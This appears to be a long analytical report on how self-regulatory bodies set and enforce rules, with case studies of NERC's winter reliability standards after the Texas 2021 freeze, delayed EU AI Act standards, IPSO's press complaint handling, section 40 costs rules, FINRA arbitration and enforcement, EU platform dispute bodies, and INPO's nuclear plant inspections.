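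FERC's power to order a standard also conflicted with the industry's vote, because if the voters rejected every draft, NERC could not follow both its own procedures and FERC's order. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to revise its rules to fix this. That September it turned down requests to reconsider, in the *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010). Under section 321 of NERC's rules, the trustees can now bypass the normal process and send FERC a standard that the industry has not approved.

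### Ten years of voluntary winter preparation

In February 2011 a cold front froze equipment at power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and grid operators had to cut power to customers. In a joint report that August, FERC and NERC recommended, among other things, that plant owners insulate pipes, build windbreaks, train staff for winter and design new plants for the lowest temperature recorded nearby.

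Regulators had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989. The 2011 report found that those recommendations were not mandatory and that plants had gradually stopped following them (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). FERC and NERC therefore also saw a benefit in amending the reliability standards to make plant owners prepare and carry out winter plans.

NERC's standards committee accepted a request for a standard on cold weather preparedness in September 2012, and a team of five people from power companies began work on it. More than 200 people joined the team's webinar the following March. Two weeks later, NERC's staff told the team that two other committees wanted the project to stop. According to NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013), those committees blamed the failures of 2011 on companies "not sharing institutional knowledge and business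 practices". They preferred a voluntary guideline. The team gave way, noting that the prevailing opinion in the industry was against a standard, and the standards committee rejected the request on 5 June 2013.

So the proposal failed before anyone voted on a draft. Earl Shockley, a former NERC official who had worked on the 2011 report, told S&P Global (2021) that industry groups had fought mandatory standards, arguing that they could improve winter preparation on their own. FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard anyway, but did not do so then.

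Texas then required companies to file statements that they were ready for winter, and Texas RE, the regional body that works with NERC there, began visiting plants. Texas RE's *Reliability Success Story* explains that these visits were voluntary. After another cold spell in 2014, NERC's staff again told plant owners to follow the guideline. In January 2018, cold weather disrupted 183 generating units in the south-central states, and investigators found that more than a third of the affected owners and operators had no winter plan. The investigators recommended new or revised mandatory standards in July 2019, and NERC began drafting in March 2020.

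### Texas in February 2021

The next severe freeze came before NERC had finished. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes the largest deliberate power cut in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages. At one point, operators had nine minutes to prevent further automatic shutdowns that could have blacked out the entire Texas grid.

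Plant owners had been free to ignore the most important advice. FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said that the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on", according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021), though that overlooks the guideline and the site visits. Texas's unusual independence doesn't explain why owners had this freedom. FERC has no jurisdiction over the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), but NERC's president said that NERC did have jurisdiction over reliability there, according to Hart Energy's *Regulators Issue Standards to Prevent Another Texas Grid Freeze*.

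It is less clear how much the standard rejected in 2013 would have helped. Only 26 of the failed generating units in ERCOT's area, or 7%, had no winter plan. Across the whole affected region, 81% of the failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the units were supposed to withstand. A rule that only required companies to write plans would therefore have changed little. But the request also called for companies to carry out their plans, which might have helped if somebody had checked the equipment.

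NERC could have addressed the largest single cause of the failures, frozen equipment at power plants, which accounted for 44% of them. But no electricity standard could have prevented them all, because problems with the supply of natural gas caused another 27%, and NERC has no authority over gas wells.

### The binding standards that followed

NERC submitted its first winter requirements in June 2021, only four months after the disaster, because it had begun drafting them the year before. Standards for the equipment took longer.

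| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | FERC and NERC recommend winter preparation |
| June 2013 | NERC's standards committee rejects a mandatory standard |
| August 2021 | FERC approves the first winter requirements, including written plans |
| February 2023 | FERC approves the first standard on protecting equipment from freezing, and orders changes |
| June 2024 | FERC approves a second version, and orders more changes within nine months |
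| September 2025 | FERC approves a third version, which takes effect on 1 October |

Approval did not require companies to act at once. The 2023 standard had still not taken effect when FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) replaced it. The second version took effect in October 2024, more than 13 years after the 2011 freeze.

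Many voters resisted even after the deaths in Texas. In the first ballot on the second version, more than 56% of the weighted vote went against it, according to RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard*. Some of this opposition may have been bargaining over details, since first drafts often do badly. NERC's *Board Open Meeting Agenda Package* records that a standard on planning for extreme temperatures won less than 19% in its first ballot in 2024. But FERC had set a deadline for the winter standard, and the chair of NERC's trustees warned that they might have to act themselves if the draft failed again. The trustees eventually used section 321 to send FERC a winter standard without the voters' approval, as RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* reported.

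FERC's main complaint about the second version was its vague exemptions. A plant owner could decline to fit freeze protection on grounds such as "unreasonable cost" or "good business practices". The third version removed those phrases and listed the acceptable reasons. An enforcement body, usually one of NERC's regional partners, must now approve each exemption, and the owner must review it at least every three years.

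An owner can still get an exemption if the work would cost so much that the plant would close early. A council of grid operators and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, both objected that such claims would be hard to judge objectively. FERC declined to send the standard back again because it thought companies would gain more from settled rules than from another round of improvements. Instead, it ordered NERC to report on the exemptions every two years from October 2026 to October 2034.

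The early results are encouraging, but nobody has yet separated the effect of NERC's standards from other causes. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) reported that power plant outages in the winter of 2024–25 were about as common as in the past. Most of the exemptions went to wind and solar units, probably because of ice on blades and snow on panels. Two severe storms in early 2026 then caused no significant disruption. A joint review that FERC announced that September found that plants had performed better than in earlier winter storms. It attributed the improvement partly to the standards, but also to earlier preparation by generators and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Texas had also made winter protection mandatory under its own rules, and ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) described plans for at least 450 inspections that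 winter.

NERC is now trying to write standards faster. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) describes proposals for simpler ballots and a quicker route for urgent projects, which NERC's trustees accepted in February 2026. In the meantime, NERC can issue alerts. The trustees approved one in April 2026, after data centres and other large computing sites had repeatedly disconnected from the grid without warning. The alert lists "essential actions" for grid companies, and NERC asks them what they have done about each, but skipping an action does not in itself break a reliability standard.

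### India's missing gaming regulators

NERC already had a staff and a rulebook when Congress gave it legal powers, but India's government tried to delegate rule-setting for online games to bodies it had not yet chosen. In April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its internet rules so that self-regulatory bodies would decide which real-money games were allowed. Each body would have gaming companies as members but had to operate at arm's length from them, and could start work only after the ministry designated it.

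The ministry never designated a self-regulatory body. Industry groups applied, but officials reportedly considered them too close to the large gaming companies. This also delayed the gaming companies' new duties, which would begin only three months after the government had designated at least three bodies, unless it chose to act sooner.

In August 2025 India's parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act. It bans online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance, and provides for a government authority to oversee other online games. The industry lost much of its business and its chance to help write the rules.

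### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union has experienced standards organisations, but they have been late with the standards for its AI Act. The Act sets general requirements, on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, for "high-risk" AI systems such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards by April 2025. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's official journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

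CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The first of the drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month the two organisations agreed on emergency measures, including letting some delayed standards skip the final vote if they had passed an earlier one. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies might have had to obey the law before the standards existed. They could have tried to show compliance in other ways, since the Act does not make the standards compulsory, but the Commission preferred to postpone the requirements. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, moves the start to no later than 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own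 safety laws, such as medical devices.

If the standards organisations fail to deliver, the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which it writes itself and which give companies the same presumption of compliance.

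## Resolving complaints: decisions a body can make but not impose

Many self-regulatory bodies wait for a member of the public to complain before deciding whether a firm has broken a rule, and they judge complaints one at a time. Most large British newspapers have given this job to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which applies the industry's Editors' Code. IPSO can make a newspaper print a correction. It also has a contractual power to fine publishers up to £1 million, but it has not used that power since it opened in 2014.

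### Where IPSO came from

From 1991 the Press Complaints Commission, another industry body, handled complaints against newspapers. It lost its credibility in 2011, when the Guardian revealed how journalists at the News of the World had hacked into people's voicemail. The government asked a judge, Sir Brian Leveson, to investigate the press, and he concluded that the commission was "little more than a complaints-handling body".

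Leveson wanted the industry to set up a stronger regulator and a separate body to check that regulator's independence. A Royal Charter provided for the separate body, the Press Recognition Panel, which opened in 2014. In 2016 the Panel approved a regulator called Impress, whose members are mostly small publications. Impress was still the only approved regulator when it passed its latest three-yearly review, according to the Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

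The big publishers gave Leveson their own plan in July 2012, before he reported. He rejected it as a whole. In *IPSO*, a highly critical study, Ramsay and Barnett (2021) divided the plan into 84 components and found that Leveson had accepted only 16. About three-quarters went into IPSO's founding documents anyway. IPSO started with the publishers of about 90% of national newspapers by circulation, although the Guardian and the Financial Times, among others, deal with complaints themselves. IPSO has no current plans to seek the panel's approval, according to Hilary Benn MP's *Press standards* (2025).

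### From complaint to correction

Complaining to IPSO is free, but complaints must normally arrive within four months of publication. Under IPSO's *Regulations* (2024), staff first check that a complaint falls within IPSO's remit and describes a possible breach of the code. Anyone may complain about a significant inaccuracy. Other complaints usually have to come from the person affected or, if there is a strong public interest, from a group representing those affected.

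Some complaints fail because of the code's wording. In 2015 more than 400 people complained about a column in the Sun that called migrants "cockroaches". The code's discrimination clause protects only individuals, and the column had not singled anyone out, so IPSO rejected every complaint under that clause. Ramsay and Barnett report that 16,317 complaints cited the clause between October 2014 and December 2018, and that IPSO upheld two of them. IPSO itself cannot widen the clause, because the code belongs to a committee on which publishers hold 10 of the 15 seats.

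If IPSO rejects a complaint, the complainant has seven days to ask for a review. But IPSO doesn't have to explain in writing why it rejected a complaint about accuracy, and without an explanation it is hard to know what to challenge.

Persistence can help a complainant. In 2025 the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a non-profit group, complained to IPSO that the Daily Mail had compared the average price of all electric cars with the price of a small petrol car. IPSO saw no possible breach. The group then paid for a poll, which few complainants could afford to do. Of the 2,187 people polled, 64% understood the article in the way IPSO had said readers would not. Tobitt's *Daily Mail amends electric car story after Yougov poll* reports that IPSO reopened the case and the two sides agreed on new wording.

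If a complaint gets through, the publisher has up to 28 days to settle it before IPSO normally investigates. IPSO works largely by letter and email and relies on both sides for the information it needs. In October 2023 it closed a BBC complaint against the Irish News because of a related court case, on the understanding that the newspaper would report when the case ended. The newspaper didn't, and IPSO heard from the BBC instead the following July. IPSO later upheld the complaint. It also raised concerns that the newspaper had failed to supply relevant information, according to Tobitt in *Irish News ‘overstated’ audience plant allegations against Stephen Nolan show, says IPSO*.

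IPSO's board can start an inquiry without a complaint if it suspects a serious breach, but this power does not cover the accuracy clause. That is a large gap, because more than three-quarters of complaints in 2025 cited accuracy. IPSO may also be reluctant to act when complaints come from people not involved in the story. In 2017 the Times reported on a child placed with Muslim foster carers, and more than 250 people complained that the original story was inaccurate. IPSO took up a complaint from the local council about a follow-up article but none about the original. It said the original would be hard to investigate without somebody who knew the facts.

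Many investigations end in mediation. IPSO can also close a complaint if it considers the publisher's offer satisfactory, even if the complainant disagrees. A settlement can get an article corrected quickly, but it leaves no finding that the newspaper broke the code, so a newspaper can settle ten similar complaints without adding a breach to its official record.

The remaining cases go to a committee of 12, made up of IPSO's chair, six independent members and five people with experience in the industry. None of them may be a serving editor. If the committee upholds a complaint, it can require the newspaper to publish a correction or the ruling, and it decides where this appears. It cannot fine the newspaper or award the complainant money.

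Newspapers have good reason to comply at this last stage. IPSO's *Scheme Membership Agreement* (2025) requires publishers to carry out IPSO's decisions promptly, and IPSO can ask a court to enforce it. When IPSO ruled in 2026 that the Express website had wrongly reported a comparison between a political party and the Nazis as fact, the website changed its headline and added a correction. IPSO therefore has real authority over corrections, at least in the few cases that get that far.

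### The power to investigate and fine

A correction deals with one article. If a newsroom keeps making the same mistake, IPSO can open a standards investigation, in which a three-person panel can demand documents and question editors. Depending on what the panel finds, IPSO's board can fine the publisher, charge it for the investigation or expel it.

Leveson had recommended this power for breaches that were "serious or systemic". The publishers used the same phrase when they announced IPSO in July 2013, but by October they had changed it to "serious and systemic". Under the new wording, a newspaper could argue that a single cruel intrusion into a family's grief was not systemic, or that misleading readers in small ways every week was not serious. IPSO has denied that the change makes a significant difference, saying that both versions imply serious wrongdoing, but on an ordinary reading the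 second is harder to satisfy.

The change matters most for fines. IPSO may open an investigation on several other grounds, such as a publisher's failure to obey IPSO's board or a worrying incident in a publisher's annual statement. But Ramsay and Barnett point out that IPSO's guidance allowed fines only for failures that were both serious and systemic. The high threshold therefore helps explain why IPSO has never fined anyone, but it doesn't fully explain why it has never opened an investigation.

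IPSO would need the publishers' consent to lower the threshold in its regulations. The change would require the agreement of the company through which publishers fund IPSO, and at least 66% of the publishers' votes, both overall and in two or more sectors of the industry. Publishers have votes in proportion to the fees they pay, so the biggest newspaper groups, which a tougher rule might affect most, have the most say.

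Wragg (2019), in *The Times, IPSO and the mystery of the systematic breaches sanction*, doubted that IPSO would ever issue a fine, because doing so could only endanger its own existence. The contract gives IPSO a little more protection than this suggests, because a publisher that resents a fine can normally leave only at five-year intervals and after 12 months' notice. But IPSO still needs its largest members to renew, and expelling a publisher would free that publisher from the code.

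### How 1% and 68% can both be right

In May 2026 the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* reported the outcomes of three years of complaints. The panel also confirmed that IPSO had still never launched a standards investigation or issued a fine.

| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld | Upheld as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
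| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 0.8% |

IPSO counted 555 investigations in 2025, but 191 of those were complaints about matters it was already examining because someone else had complained. The table leaves them out so that the three years are comparable.

In its annual report, IPSO claimed a "favourable outcome for complainants" in 68% of its 2025 investigations. That figure is consistent with a breakdown in Press Gazette, a trade publication, which shows that IPSO upheld 53 complaints and resolved another 193 by agreement, a total of 246 out of 364 investigations. The Press Recognition Panel divided the same 246 by all 6,284 complaints and got less than 4%.

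In March 2026 the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, complained that IPSO upheld only 1% of complaints and had never fined anybody. An IPSO spokesperson replied that the committee had ruled on 115 complaints in the previous year and upheld 46% of them (Shipton, *Pushback as Culture Secretary criticises press regulator*).

IPSO is right that the 1% figure is a poor measure. The total includes complaints about newspapers that IPSO does not regulate, and it depends heavily on how many people complain about the same article. If 1,000 people object to one headline and IPSO upholds a single lead complaint, the success rate is 0.1%, even though all 1,000 got the ruling they wanted. IPSO received 38,658 complaints in 2022 and 6,534 in 2025. Press Gazette's *Misan Harriman coverage* describes more than 100,000 submissions about a single controversy in 2026, sent through a form on a campaign website. Ofcom,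 the statutory broadcasting regulator, upheld 0.03% of complaints over eight months of 2025, so a regulator can uphold a tiny percentage of complaints without being weak.

But the 68% figure makes IPSO look more successful than it is. It leaves out everyone whose complaint IPSO rejected before investigating, and it counts every settlement as a success. In a post on the media-law blog Inforrm, the campaign group Hacked Off counted 3,785 complaints in 2025 that IPSO had dismissed at the first stage and almost 1,000 that complainants had abandoned. It argues that many people accept weak settlements because the process has worn them out. The published percentages don't show how many good complaints fail. Independent assessors would have to reread a sample of the rejected and abandoned ones to find out.

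### What IPSO does after repeated breaches

IPSO says it has issued no fines because it works with publishers early, so problems never become bad enough to need one. The best test of that explanation is how IPSO responds to serious, publicly known breaches.

In 2024 the Jewish Chronicle removed a series of articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist and apologised for them. IPSO looked into the affair, worked closely with the newspaper during the first half of 2025 and published a statement about the newspaper's standards. IPSO did not open a standards investigation because it was satisfied that the newspaper had responded decisively. The public statement was a mild consequence, but a tougher regulator might also have been lenient with a newspaper that had admitted its mistake.

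The misleading headlines at Reach, one of Britain's largest newspaper groups, are harder to explain. *Reach website rapped over ‘significantly misleading’ pensions headline* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that IPSO upheld 12 similar complaints against the Express in 2025. Another Reach website, Birmingham Live, had four misleading headlines in just over a year. By the time of the ruling covered in Press Gazette's *Express website rapped over headline claiming killer was freed ‘because he was black’*, IPSO had found five Express online headlines of 2026 in breach. IPSO responded by requiring corrections one article at a time.

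These were public findings of the same kind of breach, against the same publisher, about subjects such as pensions that IPSO itself considered important to readers. None of these headlines alone is as grave as phone hacking, and a website that publishes a great many articles will sometimes get one wrong. But if early engagement were preventing such problems, the findings should have become less frequent. The record so far suggests that IPSO's power to fine is only nominal. Its authority to order a correction is real, but the prospect of a correction doesn't seem to have deterred the Express.

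IPSO does affect newspapers in other ways. Ian Carter, an executive at the local newspaper group Iliffe, said that the time editors spend on baseless complaints about court reports is the biggest deterrent to covering courts. If he is right, the complaints process burdens careful newspapers as well as careless ones. But IPSO says an external review found it to be independent and a good influence on the industry. InPublishing reported that the review also left IPSO's board to consider new sanctions for upheld complaints.

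### The costs rule that never started

Parliament expected publishers to need an incentive to join an approved regulator. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have provided one by changing who pays the legal costs when somebody sues a newspaper.

In English courts the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher outside the approved system could have been ordered to pay both sides' costs even if it won, while a publisher inside it would have been protected from paying the other side's costs. Suppose a libel claim costs each side £200,000 and the newspaper has a 90% chance of winning. Under the ordinary rule, if the winner recovers everything, the newspaper has a 10% chance of paying £400,000, so its expected legal bill is £40,000. Under section 40, an unapproved newspaper would normally have paid the full £400,000 whatever the verdict. A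 newspaper that fights several such claims a year would have had a strong reason to join the approved system.

The section could not apply at first because there was no approved regulator. Ministers chose not to bring it into force when the Press Recognition Panel opened in 2014, or after the panel approved Impress in 2016. They held a consultation instead and announced in March 2018 that they would repeal the section. The UK Government's *Assessment of Impacts* later explained that ministers believed standards had risen without the section and that newspapers were already losing income as readers moved online. Most publishers had also made clear that they would never join an approved regulator.

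The industry's main objection was that the rule was unfair. In its briefing for the final debates, the News Media Association's *Media Bill* (2024) argued that a newspaper would have to pay even after a court had accepted that its article was true. The objection is strong, but it rather overstates how automatic the rule was. In *Leveson*, Whitmey (2024) replied that courts could have shifted costs only where they found it reasonable and just, and that ministers had no evidence for their claim that the section would ruin newspapers. The Press Recognition Panel told Parliament that, without the section, only people who could afford to sue would be able to hold most publishers to account.

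The *Media Act 2024* repealed section 40 from 24 July 2024. No publisher ever faced the rule, so nobody can tell whether it would have worked. The big publishers had also prepared for it with contracts that let them leave IPSO on seven days' notice if it applies for recognition, unless the industry has agreed to the terms of the charter. If IPSO had sought recognition to protect its members from legal costs, it could have lost those members within weeks.

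### FINRA's arbitration awards

An American investor who thinks a broker has cheated her usually has to take the dispute to arbitration run by FINRA, because her account agreement requires it. She is in a far stronger position than someone complaining to IPSO, because the arbitrators can order the firm to pay her and their award is final. Courts will overturn it only on narrow grounds such as fraud or serious misconduct by an arbitrator.

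The firm has 30 days to pay, unless it asks a court to set the award aside. If it does neither, FINRA can give it 21 days' notice and then suspend it, which stops it from doing business as a broker. Since 2010, a firm that owes money to a customer cannot avoid suspension by arguing that it is unable to pay. The customer can also have a court turn the award into a judgment and pursue the firm's assets like any other creditor.

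The threat of suspension leaves a healthy firm very little choice. If it earns $5 million a year and owes a customer $1 million, it will pay to stay in business. A failing firm with $200,000 left may prefer to close, and after that it no longer needs its licence. Congress's auditors estimated that investors received nothing from nearly half of the awards they won against brokers in 1998, mostly because the firms had already left the industry. Those investors would have needed money set aside in advance, through compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, since a stricter threat of suspension would not have helped them.

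### Europe's non-binding dispute bodies

The European Union has created complaint bodies with much less power over firms than FINRA has. Under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, users can take a dispute to a private body certified by a national regulator if a platform has removed their post or rejected their report of someone else's. These bodies depend largely on fees from the platforms but must be independent of them.

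Under the Act, users pay little or nothing, and the dispute body should normally decide within 90 days. If the user wins, the platform has to cover the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Platforms must also take part in good faith, and regulators can fine them if they don't. But the Act expressly denies the dispute bodies the power to impose a binding settlement, so a platform that loses has to pay these costs but can leave the post as it was.

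A platform may also fail to send the body the post in dispute. One of the largest bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe, can then decide in the user's favor by default, even though nobody outside the platform has reviewed the post. The platform still doesn't have to restore it.

In the first half of 2025 the bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is far above IPSO's rate for all complaints, but it doesn't measure what the platforms did after the rulings.

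The Act requires platforms to report the share of decisions they have implemented, which is the more useful number, but it also depends on which decisions are counted. Suppose a body decides 100 disputes, 48 for the platform and 52 for users, and the platform acts on 26 of the 52. The platform has complied with half of the decisions that required it to act. If it also counted the 48 it won, it could report a rate of 74%.

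## Finding and punishing violations

IPSO and the European dispute bodies usually learn of problems from complaints. A regulator that relies on complaints will miss whatever outsiders cannot see, such as a broker's false records or a reactor operator asleep at night. FINRA, the US securities regulator, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) send inspectors into firms, and both can punish a firm for what the inspectors find. FINRA uses legal powers and public penalties. INPO cannot fine anyone and relies on private grades, pressure from other chief executives and the industry's insurer.

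### How FINRA finds violations

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public to join a national securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to them. Individual brokers must register too, so FINRA can discipline people as well as companies. A firm that left FINRA would have to give up most of its business, whereas a newspaper can leave IPSO when its contract ends and keep publishing.

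FINRA examines riskier firms more often. In 2026 its chief executive, Robert Cook, said that the longest gap between examinations of lower-risk firms would grow from four years to six, according to the law firm Katten (2026). Firms will also get more notice. FINRA says it will monitor lower-risk firms in other ways between examinations, but the change still carries some danger because a dishonest firm has an incentive to look low-risk.

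Much of the monitoring is done by computer. According to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, which its staff search for signs of manipulation. That year FINRA also reviewed about 75,000 advertisements and other sales messages and received nearly 12,000 complaints from investors. It can punish only its members and the people registered with them, so it passed 1,369 suspected cases of market abuse to the SEC and other authorities.

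### From suspicion to penalty

FINRA's enforcement lawyers get most of their cases from examiners and other staff who have noticed something wrong, as Eckert and Paredes (2026) explain in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*. The lawyers can then demand documents and question people under oath under FINRA's Rule 8210. Refusing to cooperate is a violation for which FINRA can bar a broker from the industry.

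When FINRA's lawyers think they can prove a violation, they tell the firm what charges they expect to recommend and give it at least 30 days to reply. Most cases against firms end in a negotiated settlement, in which the firm accepts a penalty and gives up its right to a hearing, usually without admitting or denying FINRA's allegations.

If the two sides cannot agree, FINRA files a complaint and a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee of up to 15 people, most from outside the industry. FINRA's board may also review the decision. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty, and after that to a federal appeals court.

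Few firms take their case all the way to court. Even an innocent firm might settle if FINRA offered to accept $300,000 and the firm expected to spend $500,000 on lawyers before any court heard its case. The long series of appeals therefore restrains FINRA's staff less than it appears to.

FINRA's by-laws give the National Adjudicatory Council the job of approving settlements, which should provide some check, but the council delegated this job many years ago to the Office of Disciplinary Affairs. The office's members all work for FINRA, though separately from the enforcement lawyers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the council has formal authority over settlements and the office has real authority.

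### What FINRA's penalties add up to

The latest official figures cover 2024.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Repayments to investors ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
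| Individuals barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |
| Individuals suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 |

In these five years, FINRA expelled 19 of its more than 3,000 member firms but imposed 1,102 bars on individuals. Barring the broker who cheated a customer is often easier to justify than closing the firm, which may employ hundreds of people who did nothing wrong.

The best available count for 2025 comes from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which found 431 disciplinary actions, 22% fewer than in 2024, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because Eversheds Sutherland counted 552 actions for 2024 and FINRA counted 730. FINRA's total includes minor violations and cases it handles for stock exchanges, which may explain the difference.

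Total sanctions, including repayments to investors and surrendered profits, rose by 77% to $154 million. Most of the increase came from repayments and surrendered profits, which rose from about $28 million to $79 million (total sanctions minus fines). Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* instead attributes the increase largely to a single $26 million fine against two companies in the Robinhood brokerage group, for poor supervision and weak controls on money laundering. That fine does explain the rise in fines, which would otherwise have fallen by 15%.

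The number of cases has been falling for about a decade, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). One analysis of the 2025 figures called them "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. The decline may also have happened because brokers have become more careful or because FINRA is settling more problems informally, and a count of cases cannot show which explanation is right. The Robinhood fine is some evidence that FINRA still punishes large firms when it finds serious breaches.

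InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives at small firms think FINRA targets their firms because they cannot afford to fight back. FINRA also keeps the money it collects in fines. It put $27.7 million into its examination and disciplinary systems and related programmes in 2025, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* (2026). Keeping the fines makes FINRA harder to defend against the charge that it fines firms to raise money, though it doesn't prove the charge.

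### The 2026 review

FINRA itself commissioned the review by Eckert, a law professor, and Paredes, a former SEC commissioner. They held dozens of meetings with staff, firms, investor groups and state regulators, and made 24 recommendations in June 2026. They did not analyse FINRA's cases or ask whether it should bring more or fewer, and examinations and hearings were outside their remit. Their report is therefore useful for understanding how FINRA treats an accused firm, but it cannot show how many violations FINRA misses.

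Several recommendations would help accused firms. FINRA would explain its suspicions to a firm earlier, and would generally have to bring a case within a fixed period, such as five years for violations of its own rules. The National Adjudicatory Council might again review settlements. Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* (2026) concluded that some of the changes would significantly strengthen firms' position in the process.

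The riskiest proposal may be to let firms challenge FINRA's demands for information before a neutral official. FINRA's cases depend on documents that the firms hold, and a rich firm could use such challenges to delay an investigation. To limit this risk, Eckert and Paredes suggested charging a fee, penalising frivolous challenges and making an exception for urgent cases.

Other recommendations would make small penalties easier to use. FINRA's fast procedure for minor violations covers a limited set of rules and caps fines at $2,500. Eckert and Paredes would extend it to more rules and raise the cap. They would also have FINRA do more to get problems fixed before they reach the enforcement lawyers. Cook welcomed the report and promised a public enforcement manual, but said a full response would take time.

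### How INPO inspects a reactor

The nuclear industry founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Members fund INPO through dues, and their chief executives make up most of its board. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, lists its features in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. By then, all 26 of the country's nuclear utilities were members.

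Around 2010, INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for up to two years. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two finalizing its report.

Inspectors who run reactors themselves can recognize a badly run control room, and they take ideas back to their own plants. They might go easy on colleagues, and the permanent staff are there partly to prevent that. Members help write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to slides published by the think tank CSIS.

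INPO grades each plant, and in the 1980s the lowest grade was 5. Inspectors present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives meet privately once a year and see all the plants ranked from best to worst. The executive whose plant ranks last has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant could ruin.

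Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this shared danger. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The federal Price-Anderson Act would also require all the other owners to help pay for any damage beyond the plant's own insurance.

INPO's grades can also affect what a utility pays for insurance. In 1984 the industry's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required the Philadelphia Electric Company, as a condition of cover, to let INPO send the insurer every evaluation of the company's reactors. Devanney, a blogger who greatly prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Federal rules require reactor owners to be insured, so if that is right, they have to join INPO in practice even though membership is legally optional.

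INPO can also inform the NRC, which can close a plant. King and Lenox wrote that INPO had shown the NRC its assessments twice, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

Reactors have become more reliable since INPO began. Claims Journal (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the late 2000s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident and every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

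### Peach Bottom

One of INPO's hardest cases in the 1980s was Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter to the NRC later that month (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the chief executive that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to correct their staff. INPO returned a year later, ahead of schedule, found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were defensive, so INPO followed up with a special letter, another visit and a private meeting between Pate and the two top executives. The NRC was making similar criticisms by then. In October 1986 INPO saw some improvement and improved the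 grade from 5 to 4.

The control room had not improved. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behaviour to management and, when that changed nothing, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on shift.

The company's own investigation then produced allegations that almost every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some time in the preceding months. Interviewees described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

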